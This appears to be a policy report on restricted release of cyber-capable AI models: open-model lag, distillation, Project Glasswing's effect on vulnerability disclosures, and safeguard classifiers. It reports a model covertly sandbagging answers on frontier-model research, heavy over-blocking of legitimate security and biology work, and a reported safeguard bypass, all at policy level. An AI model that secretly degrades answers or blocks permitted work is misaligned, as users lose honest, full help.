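Graphistry tested models on investigating security incidents. According to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026), GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, the best result for an open model and level with some closed ones. Claude Opus solved 35 when run with Graphistry's own software. eWeek concluded that the two tests support a narrow claim about assisted analysis and do not show that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos at writing exploits or running whole attacks.

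Government testers at CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview and other closed models, whose outer safeguards were switched off. In CAISI's version of ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

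A stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3, came out in July, and the two governments tested it together. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 gained full control of the target in none of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. In AISI's simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

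So the June report was wrong about the best American models. It was right about some tasks if the comparison is limited to models that ordinary customers could buy, although CAISI still rated GLM-5.2 below two of those models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

By August the claim had become more plausible. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, its next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested. After repeating its test of web applications, Semgrep wrote in *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* that the new models were catching up with the frontier "but aren't there yet". Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag would put GLM-5.3, announced in August, level with the closed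 models of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

### Independent development and chip controls

GLM-5.3 came out only two months after GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), both use the same base model and every gain came from post-training, which refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Part of this training was practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments. A company that already has a good base model can therefore improve a dangerous skill quickly, without another company's help.

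Lambert had expected the rising cost of training to leave open developers further behind, but he now thinks they are catching up. He and Brand suggest several reasons. Chinese companies have small, focused teams and lower costs. They also have fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their computing power for research. Copying a result that someone else has shown to be possible is also cheaper than achieving it first.

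US export controls on advanced AI chips were supposed to prevent this, and they are the longest-running test of whether restriction slows a determined rival. The results are mixed. DeepSeek built R1, which it claimed rivaled the best closed systems, while the controls were in force. Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to a US Justice Department case that Gomes cites. Lambert believes Chinese companies' use of smuggled chips, and of chips in countries such as Malaysia, has grown a great deal since then. The developer of the LongCat models says it trained a recent one entirely on Chinese chips, which Brand considers very likely true.

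This evidence shows that the controls leak, but they may still be useful. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China has about 15%. Pukar Hamal, who runs the software company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China still lacks the most advanced chips it would need to compete at the frontier. Without the controls, a lag of four to eight months might have been shorter or disappeared, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

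Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) argues that every move to protect the American lead gives rivals another reason to work around it. The model trained on Chinese chips fits this view. But China might well have wanted its own chip industry anyway, so one model is weak evidence that the controls caused its effort to build one.

### Distillation

On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap, but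 two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Lambert agrees with the second view, for technical reasons. Post-training has two main parts. In the first, the model imitates worked examples, and answers from Claude or GPT make good examples, especially if they include the reasoning behind them. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Lambert thinks most new ability now comes from reinforcement learning, where distillation helps much less.

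Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, disagrees, arguing that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable because a strong American model can grade the weaker model's attempts. Lambert replies that a large training run involves tens of millions of attempts, so using Fable or GPT-5.6 to grade them would be extremely expensive and probably too slow. He also says researchers who tried the strongest available model as the teacher have not found that it gives the best results. He adds that if distillation were enough, any laboratory could catch up with GLM or Kimi K3 by training on their outputs, which has not happened.

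This is a good argument that distillation is not the whole explanation, but distillation may still help. Lambert accepts that Chinese laboratories use outputs from models such as Opus, and thinks these can gain them "a few months on a specific domain". Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not answer Axios' request for comment.

Views also differ on what a distilled model can do. A White House memorandum of 23 April held that such models look comparable to the original on selected benchmarks but don't match its full performance. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* similarly argues that benchmarks understate the real gap, because distilled models do worse on unusual tasks. It presumes the model was heavily distilled from Claude Opus. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that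 the memorandum's claim no longer holds consistently, citing the cybersecurity skills of an earlier model, GLM-5.1.

The dispute over distillation matters for restricted release because outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. Keeping a model to a few trusted partners should lengthen the lag if distillation explains most of the catch-up, but will make little difference if it explains little. Mythos Preview doesn't settle the dispute. No Chinese model had clearly matched it by July, but the usual lag is four to seven months, so probably none would have done so even if Mythos Preview had been on sale.

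### Theft, bought access and competitors

A thief who copies a model's weights has the same model immediately, and can take it before any release. There is little public evidence about how often this happens, partly because successful thieves have good reason to keep quiet. Weights can also leak after a developer shares them. In the best-known case, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week somebody had put them online for anyone to download. The vetted programmes of 2026 avoid that risk by letting partners use the model without giving them its weights.

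Buying access is even faster once a model is on general sale. Criminals already trade stolen account keys and prompts that get past safeguards, but the provider still monitors their use and can ban them. The security researcher Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, therefore expects serious attackers to avoid closed models and modify open ones, which he considers only a few months behind. He concludes that restriction is "a losing battle", since stopping the spread would take more cooperation than the US and China have managed on other issues.

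Other American companies can close the gap much faster than Chinese ones. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests, with the outer safeguards off, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of hard hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 66%, although Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits. By late June a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was outperforming Mythos 5 on important benchmarks, according to Axios. The competitor's own restrictions determine whether an adversary can use its model as a substitute. A company that restricts its model alone may gain only weeks before another American model reaches a similar level, while a rule that binds all American developers could remain effective until an open model reaches that level.

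Chinese developers may sometimes delay releases too. Z.ai held back the public release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access first.

### What the months are worth

By AISI's figures, an open model of similar ability would appear four to seven months after Mythos Preview was announced, between early August and early November. The first half of that range was probably too early, given Epoch AI's result for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, forecast an open rival to Fable by the end of 2026. Opportunistic misusers may have to wait longer if they want to run a model on their own computers. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware reached frontier performance within a year.

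Open substitutes are usually cheaper when they arrive. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Four months is long enough to find a flaw, write a patch and get it to most users, if Landolt and colleagues are right that users take about nine weeks to install one. It is too short to replace old hospital equipment or industrial machinery that no longer gets updates. Defenders can waste the time even on modern software. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. An attacker who works from published fixes doesn't need a model that finds flaws as well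 as Mythos.

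## What early access did for software defenders

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders because it did not expect the model's lead to last. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it predicted that many other developers would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Early access would give the owners of important software time to search their own code for flaws before then. Outsiders can check part of what this head start achieved by looking at the flaws that have been published.

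### Who received Mythos Preview

Partners received early access to the model for defensive work on their own products and on open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned.

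IBM joined on 19 May. The expansion on 2 June added about 150 organisations from industries that the first group had barely covered, including power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic did not name them, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

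Companies in China and Russia could not get early access to Mythos Preview because Anthropic does not offer its services in either country. Since September 2025, it has also refused companies with majority Chinese ownership wherever they operate. That rule is older than Mythos Preview and covers all of Anthropic's models.

The project also left out independent researchers, who search companies' software for flaws and are often paid for each valid report. Volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply through a separate programme, but most other defenders had to wait. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, at least a thousand times as many as it had let into the project by June.

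The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* noted in June that people outside the list of approved users had already gained access once.

### How far ahead the model was

A head start helps defenders little if everyone else has a model that is nearly as good. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. The model had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

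Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes continued improvement on single hacking exercises and much greater improvement on long simulated attacks. The model solved 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it completed all the steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts in May and became the first model to complete the institute's second simulated network.

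These networks had no active defenders. Quinn stresses in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that AISI therefore couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

CAISI's comparison with GPT-5.5 showed that Mythos Preview's lead over other American models was also smaller than the publicity suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* cites sceptics who pointed out that the launch of GPT-5.5, a close rival, caused no catastrophe. On an academic test with 898 real vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. The public version of GPT-5.5 restricted high-risk cyber requests, but for some tasks the partners had only a modest advantage over other American firms after the first few weeks.

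Partners still reported large gains. Mozilla made 271 fixes in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had made with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic collected these results from its own partners, and none of the results included a comparison group.

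### Firms with access and firms without

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London examines about 177,000 software flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. The data come from public lists in which software makers and other bodies record each flaw they disclose. The study assigns each flaw to the firms whose products it affects.

The 13 firms with access are the launch partners, Anthropic and IBM. Mosk mainly compares them with 267 Chinese firms, which could not get the model at any point. A second comparison uses 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. That comparison stops at the end of May because some of those firms may have joined in the June expansion.

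The method, known as difference-in-differences, takes the change at the firms with access and subtracts the change at the others over the same months. If N is the number of flaws a firm publishes in a month, the equation is

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error,

where access is 1 once a firm has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect allows for Microsoft always publishing more flaws than a small router maker. The month effect removes anything that raised or lowered every firm's numbers at once. What remains, β, is the extra growth at firms with access. From October 2025 to September 2026 it was 0.784, and since e^0.784 is about 2.19, those firms' disclosures rose by roughly 120% relative to the Chinese firms. They had averaged 29 a month each before the launch, so this means about 36 more per firm each month.

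| Flaws disclosed | Comparison group | Increase at firms with access |
|---|---|---|
| All | Chinese firms, to September | About 120% |
| High-impact (above-median damage) | Chinese firms, to September | About 150% |
| Usable remotely without a password | Chinese firms, to September | About 110% |
| Memory errors, which AI finds most easily | Chinese firms, to September | About 90% |
| Complex flaws that no automatic test can confirm | Chinese firms, to September | About 105% |
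| All | Large non-Chinese firms, to May | About 40% |

The extra flaws were not all trivial. They also do not appear to be old reports that firms had held back, because the typical delay between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change.

The main result holds up well under technical checks. The estimated increase stays between 100% and 139% when any one of the 13 firms is left out, and a placebo test that sets the launch a year earlier finds no effect. Most Chinese vendors publish less than one flaw a month, so adding 1 before taking the logarithm hides much of their growth. But a regression that avoids this problem gives a larger effect, about a threefold increase.

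#### How much of it was Mythos

The whole increase is harder to attribute to Mythos Preview, because the Chinese firms had no access to any Anthropic model, including Opus 4.6, which came out in February, two months before the launch. Mosk separates the two effects, attributing an increase of about 63% to Mythos Preview access and about 57% to the period since Opus 4.6. Even this split is imprecise, because partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, before the launch.

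The comparison with large non-Chinese firms gives only 40%, with statistically weaker evidence. The larger figure could still be right, because the smaller one covers just April and May, and most of the growth came later. The estimates against Chinese firms were also fairly low in the first two months of access, at 27% and 68% above the level in the last month before early access began.

The later growth is also hard to attribute to Mythos Preview alone, because newer models were on the market by then and firms outside the launch group were disclosing more flaws too. Oracle's monthly disclosures rose from 28 before the launch to 67 in April and May and 719 from June to September, a steeper rise than at any of the 13 firms. Oracle may have had the model from the start, since Anthropic never named the 40 or so further organisations it admitted in April, and it praised Oracle's faster search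 for flaws in its May update. In that case, the 40% is too low. But if Oracle achieved this rise with other tools, Mythos Preview mattered less than the main result suggests.

The credits for individual flaws support the same conclusion. The average firm with access published about 4 flaws a month found by its own staff before the launch and 32 after it. This eightfold rise is good evidence that the firms' own searches had improved. But flaws reported by outsiders rose by a larger number, from about 18 a month to 54. Although some of these outsiders worked for organisations that may have had the model, credits to individuals with no stated employer also tripled, and independent researchers could use only public models.

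#### Fixing and outside researchers

More reports could have slowed repairs, but Mosk finds no sign of this. One test follows 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, reported to software makers. Firms with access fixed these no more slowly than other firms, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions also passed repairs on to users as quickly as before, typically taking a day.

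These tests cover only disclosed flaws. By late May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, while the study's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. A backlog of undisclosed flaws could therefore have built up without appearing in public records.

Outside researchers changed where they looked for flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers without that specialty. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code, and they were just as likely to stay active. Some benefit may therefore have reached firms without access, as experienced researchers turned to software that Mythos Preview had not yet searched.

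This shift was small in absolute terms, with a typical specialist reporting about one fewer flaw every two years. It may also have begun before the launch, because the specialists' reports on these firms were already gradually declining during 2025. Outside reports to the 13 firms still tripled because newcomers more than made up for the specialists who had left.

### Why the exploited share fell

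The surge of published flaws might have given attackers new targets. Mosk checked this against two public catalogues of flaws known to have been used in attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to Chinese firms.

The share of flaws exploited fell by two-thirds because the firms were disclosing more flaws. Through May, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the flaws these firms disclosed each month within three months of publication, the same number as before the launch.

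The exploited share of flaws can fall because more flaws are disclosed, even if no attacks are prevented. If disclosures rise by 120% and the number of exploited flaws stays the same, the share falls by 55%. The firms' own monthly total rose fourfold, from 29 to 116 each, which would lower the share by 75%. The measured fall of 65% lies between the two, so dilution could explain all of it. Mosk also attributes the lower share to dilution and calls the decline suggestive rather than established.

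Attacks may still have fallen by an amount too small to detect. Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, the best estimate is that the number of flaws exploited within three months of publication fell by about a third, but the margin of error runs from a fall of two-thirds to a rise of nearly two-fifths. Comparisons with Chinese firms are even less reliable here, because attackers exploited only eight of those firms' flaws within three months in the main period, and attacks on Chinese products typically come to light about six months after publication.

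A benefit could also take longer to appear. Zero-days are flaws that attackers are already using when the public learns of them, and the 13 firms together have only about four a month. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September. If defenders are now removing flaws that attackers would have found next year, the number of zero-days should fall later.

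Attacks did not increase, even though the extra flaws looked dangerous. The flaws scored about as high as earlier ones on a widely used system for predicting whether attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, and working exploit code appeared in proportion to disclosures. The lack of an increase is fairly good evidence against the fear that the partners' disclosures would mainly help attackers, at least in the first three months after publication.

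*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. It presents this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers use only about 1% of all published flaws within three months, so we would expect them to use about four of the 442, and two is too close to four to show anything. A flaw may also have gone unused because it was useless to attackers or because defenders fixed it in time.

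### A head start or a security gap

Supporters of the project can say that the head start worked. Companies whose products run much of the internet found many more serious flaws in their own code and fixed reported flaws as fast as before. Attackers did not visibly benefit from what the companies published. The researchers the companies displaced then searched other software.

The same figures show a gap between those with the model and those without it. Mosk concludes that restricted release "creates an asymmetry in software security between firms in different countries" and compares the restriction to an export control, although a private company imposed it. The 27 best-known Chinese firms disclosed about five flaws a month each. If access had raised that by the same 120%, each would have disclosed about six more a month.

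Leaving Chinese companies out of early access puts other countries at risk as well as China. Among Chinese products, attackers mostly exploit flaws in routers and cameras, which they infect and link into large networks. They can use these networks against targets in any country, including countries whose companies had Mythos Preview.

Volunteer maintainers can have to deal with what others do with a model they do not have themselves. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, makes this point about a later OpenAI model for vetted defenders. Large companies can afford the compliance work that vetted access requires, but the open-source projects they depend on have no security budget. O'Shei still welcomes the head start that gating gives defenders.

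Mosk's study measures what access did for the firms that had it, not what denying access to others achieved, so it cannot settle whether Anthropic should have released the model to everyone in April. Comparing the two policies would require knowing how many more flaws the excluded defenders would have fixed and how much more damage attackers would have done, and nobody observed either because general release did not happen.

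A larger measured benefit wouldn't settle the debate over restriction either, because a model that helps a hospital's security team find twice as many flaws may do the same for someone trying to break in. Critics of restriction can cite the 120% to show what excluded defenders lost, and supporters can cite the same figure to show what attackers would have gained.

### The case for wider access

Saxe argues that defenders would gain more than attackers if both had the best models. Defenders are far more numerous, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. They are also losing, which gives them more reason to change how they work and adopt anything that helps. Skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into almost any organisation by ordinary means, so AI adds little to what they can do. Saxe therefore wants powerful cyber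 models to be widely available as hosted services, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

As evidence, Saxe points out that AI tools for deceiving people have been widely available for several years without transforming attacks. As of 1 July, he had seen attackers using AI for reconnaissance, phishing and translation, but not the crisis that supporters of restriction had led people to expect. This argument is reasonable for the models attackers already had, but weaker for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public. The absence of a crisis could mean that such models are safe to release or that restriction was working.

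Defenders can also lose even when they have more people and computers. Every organisation that runs a flawed program has to install the fix, while an attacker needs to find only one that hasn't. Landolt and colleagues' estimates, in which attackers have fewer steps to complete, suggest that giving both sides the model on the same day can favour attackers even if defenders search harder.

Ondrejka (2026) argues in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that "the rules bind one side", because attackers use stolen accounts, leaked models or foreign software, whereas American defenders have to go through authorisation, procurement and audits. His main example is from July, when safety controls on commercial AI services blocked an investigation by the company Hugging Face into a break-in. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which builds AI planning software for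 military commands, and he acknowledges a commercial interest.

He also accepts the sceptics' main point. The skill a defender uses to reconstruct an attack also lets an attacker build one, and an intruder can steal a verified defender's credentials. So he asks for an access system that can handle these dangers rather than the removal of all controls.

Whether the rules restrict only defenders depends on the model and the date. In April 2026, attackers could not download any model that came close to Mythos Preview, so the restriction held back any attacker who could not steal access. By autumn, they could download open models that were good at many cyber tasks, so extra checks on defenders provided less protection.

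### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The main reply to Saxe and Ondrejka is that fixing flaws is now harder than finding them. Anthropic wrote in May that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch what the models found. If that is right, giving more people the model would mostly add to the backlog of known but unfixed flaws, while attackers could immediately exploit the flaws they found.

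Most of the evidence comes from open-source software, because Anthropic scans it and publishes the totals. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It was still early in the 90 days maintainers normally get, and some patches go out without an announcement. But several maintainers said they were badly short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

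Anthropic (2026) has since updated the figures on a public dashboard, which covers flaws of every severity that Mythos Preview and other Claude models found.

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
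| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and the backlog began well before flaws were reported to them. Outside firms had checked only a sixth of the possible flaws. Thousands of confirmed flaws had not gone to maintainers as checked reports, partly for lack of capacity and partly because someone else had already reported some of them. The dashboard lists a flaw as patched once a fix is published, though users may not have installed it.

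VulnCheck counts fewer fixes, 217 in total and only 15 since early September. It counts entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, whereas the dashboard also includes patches whose details are still secret, so the dashboard's 629 is the better total. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that neither figure covers what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The open-source totals therefore measure the whole project poorly, although they do describe the part that depends on volunteers.

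VulnCheck's other criticisms are stronger. The ledger listed about 1,650 findings as duplicates by November, up from two in September. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw first. Some of the rise may be delayed bookkeeping. But if other people are finding the same flaws without Mythos Preview, attackers can too, and Ozment's case against long secrecy applies to the findings still waiting.

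The quality of unchecked reports is another problem. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they examined, but in October Anthropic launched a scanning service that leaves maintainers to check the findings themselves. The developers of curl, a data transfer program built into a wide range of software, had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports by November. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that six were, all of low severity.

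In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft checked AI findings for maintainers, reducing thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

The shortage of people to write patches is a much weaker objection to giving wider access to companies that repair their own code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells, customers used it with Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They could work faster than volunteers because they did not have to report a flaw to someone else and wait. This supports Saxe's view that many defenders can make good use of strong models. It also shows that defenders could do a great deal without Mythos Preview, since Opus 4.7 was on general sale.

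Saxe's own list of priorities includes exposed administrator pages, missing second login steps and old software with known flaws. Organisations can fix all of these without a frontier model, but many haven't. The Stimson Center therefore sees the focus on access as a distraction. It points out that the US government tightened access to AI while proposing to cut the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency by $700 million in 2027.

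Slow patching is also a problem for supporters of restriction. A partner with a long queue of unfixed flaws benefits less from the same head start, and a longer head start would make other defenders wait longer for access.

In August Anthropic began offering more defenders the results of the model's work without the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, and that security companies are building it into their products. According to The Next Web (2026), the reasoning is that a user of such a product receives a patch or an alert and cannot ask for an exploit instead. The protection is incomplete if a customer scans somebody else's open-source code, because knowing a flaw's location already helps an attacker. A person still has to approve every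 patch, so Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that repair open-source software.

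## What safeguards block, and whom they obstruct

Most people can use a Mythos-class model only as Fable, the public version, in which safeguard classifiers screen every request. Anthropic would not release such a model to the public until it had these classifiers, so they widen access as well as limit it. The classifiers also block many people who mean no harm, most often security staff and biologists, because their ordinary work looks like the misuse Anthropic wants to prevent.

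### From request to refusal

A classifier is a smaller AI model that runs alongside the main one. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company writes rules that separate allowed content from dangerous content, develops training data from those rules, and trains the classifier on the data. The classifier then gives each new request a score that roughly estimates how likely it is to be dangerous. The main model answers requests that score below a threshold, and the system refuses those above it or passes them to a weaker model.

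When the classifiers block a request in Anthropic's own apps, the weaker model normally answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says users see a notice and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal unless they have set up a replacement model. The classifiers also screen Fable's answers and everything it reads, including files and search results, so users can trigger a block with text they never typed.

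Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous requests, but also more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past safeguards. Many jailbreaks are only slightly effective, so they may unlock harmless requests in the margin without reaching the dangerous ones beyond it.

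### Why most blocked requests are legitimate

When dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly legitimate ones. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 990 dangerous requests and 99,990 legitimate ones, so about 99 of every 100 blocked requests are legitimate.

The table shows how the result might change with the threshold.

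| Threshold | Dangerous requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High | 900 (90%) | 9,999 (0.1%) |
| Medium | 990 (99%) | 99,990 (1%) |
| Low | 999 (99.9%) | 499,950 (5%) |

Moving from the medium threshold to the low one blocks nine more dangerous requests and about 400,000 more legitimate ones, or roughly 44,000 legitimate requests for each dangerous one. If a wrongful block costs the user a dollar's worth of time, the low threshold is still worth using when each extra dangerous request would have caused more than $44,000 of harm on average. Helping somebody get closer to a biological weapon could exceed that in expected harm even if the chance of an attack is tiny, but helping somebody find a flaw in a small company's website probably would not, especially if an open model could find the same flaw.

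### What Fable 5 blocked

Fable 5 came out on 9 June with very cautious settings. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that on 10 June, the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a switch to a weaker model. It describes Fable's filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Anthropic has since narrowed the filters.

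| Topic | At launch in June | By September |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Blocked finding software flaws as well as exploiting them | Allowed finding flaws, but still blocked exploits, penetration testing and scans of compiled programs |
| Biology and chemistry | Blocked most requests | Allowed most health and educational questions, but still blocked virology, toxicology, and drug and molecular design |
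| Distillation | Blocked suspected attempts | Still blocked them, with stronger protection for the model's reasoning |
| Building frontier models | Secretly weakened the answers | Openly passed requests to a weaker model |

The fourth topic caused the most anger. Anthropic's launch announcement described only the first three, and the fourth appeared on page 13 of a 319-page technical document. If a user asked for help with, say, the infrastructure for training large models, Fable would still answer, but it would give a worse answer without telling the user it was doing so. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original wording, which listed methods such as altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activity.

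The revised document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), still gives the same reason for the restriction. Anthropic feared speeding up other developers, whose models might pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", so it wanted to prevent a control gap by keeping the capability gap open.

Hiding blocks from users had a technical advantage, because people who attack classifiers work by trial and error and every visible block gives them feedback. But users can't report a mistaken block they can't see, and they can't know whether any particular answer is the model's best.

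Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Critics of the restriction included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI labs use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere.

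Late on 10 June, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that Fable would openly pass these requests to Opus 4.8. It warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers. Outside researchers then reported a way past the cyber safeguards. On 1 July, Fable 5 returned from its suspension with a stricter classifier, which flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

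### How often the classifiers are wrong

At launch, Anthropic said safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. In August, it reported that an update had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that programmers using Claude Code should expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. In November, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

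None of these figures measures the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that a classifier blocks. The 5% counts every session with a block, whether or not the block was a mistake. The other figures are reductions from an unstated starting level. The 60% also partly reflects a rule change, since Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws and Fable 5 was not. Anthropic had also tightened Fable 5's cyber safeguards in July, so some of the improvement may only reverse that tightening.

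The overall rate can also be low even when one group of users is blocked often. If 2% of all sessions were security work and the classifiers interrupted half of them, the overall rate would rise by only one percentage point. Anthropic warns people who use Fable for routine cybersecurity tasks to "expect high fallback rates". To make it expensive to probe the safeguards, the company charges for some refusals in biology, distillation and frontier model development, where it says its false-positive rates are lowest. That implies a higher rate for cybersecurity, the remaining topic.

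A programming test gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model has to complete programming tasks by itself, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards. When the safeguards interrupted Fable, an Opus model did the task instead. The five-point loss is modest, but it would be far larger for a user who mainly does the kinds of tasks that are blocked.

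### What the safeguards prevent

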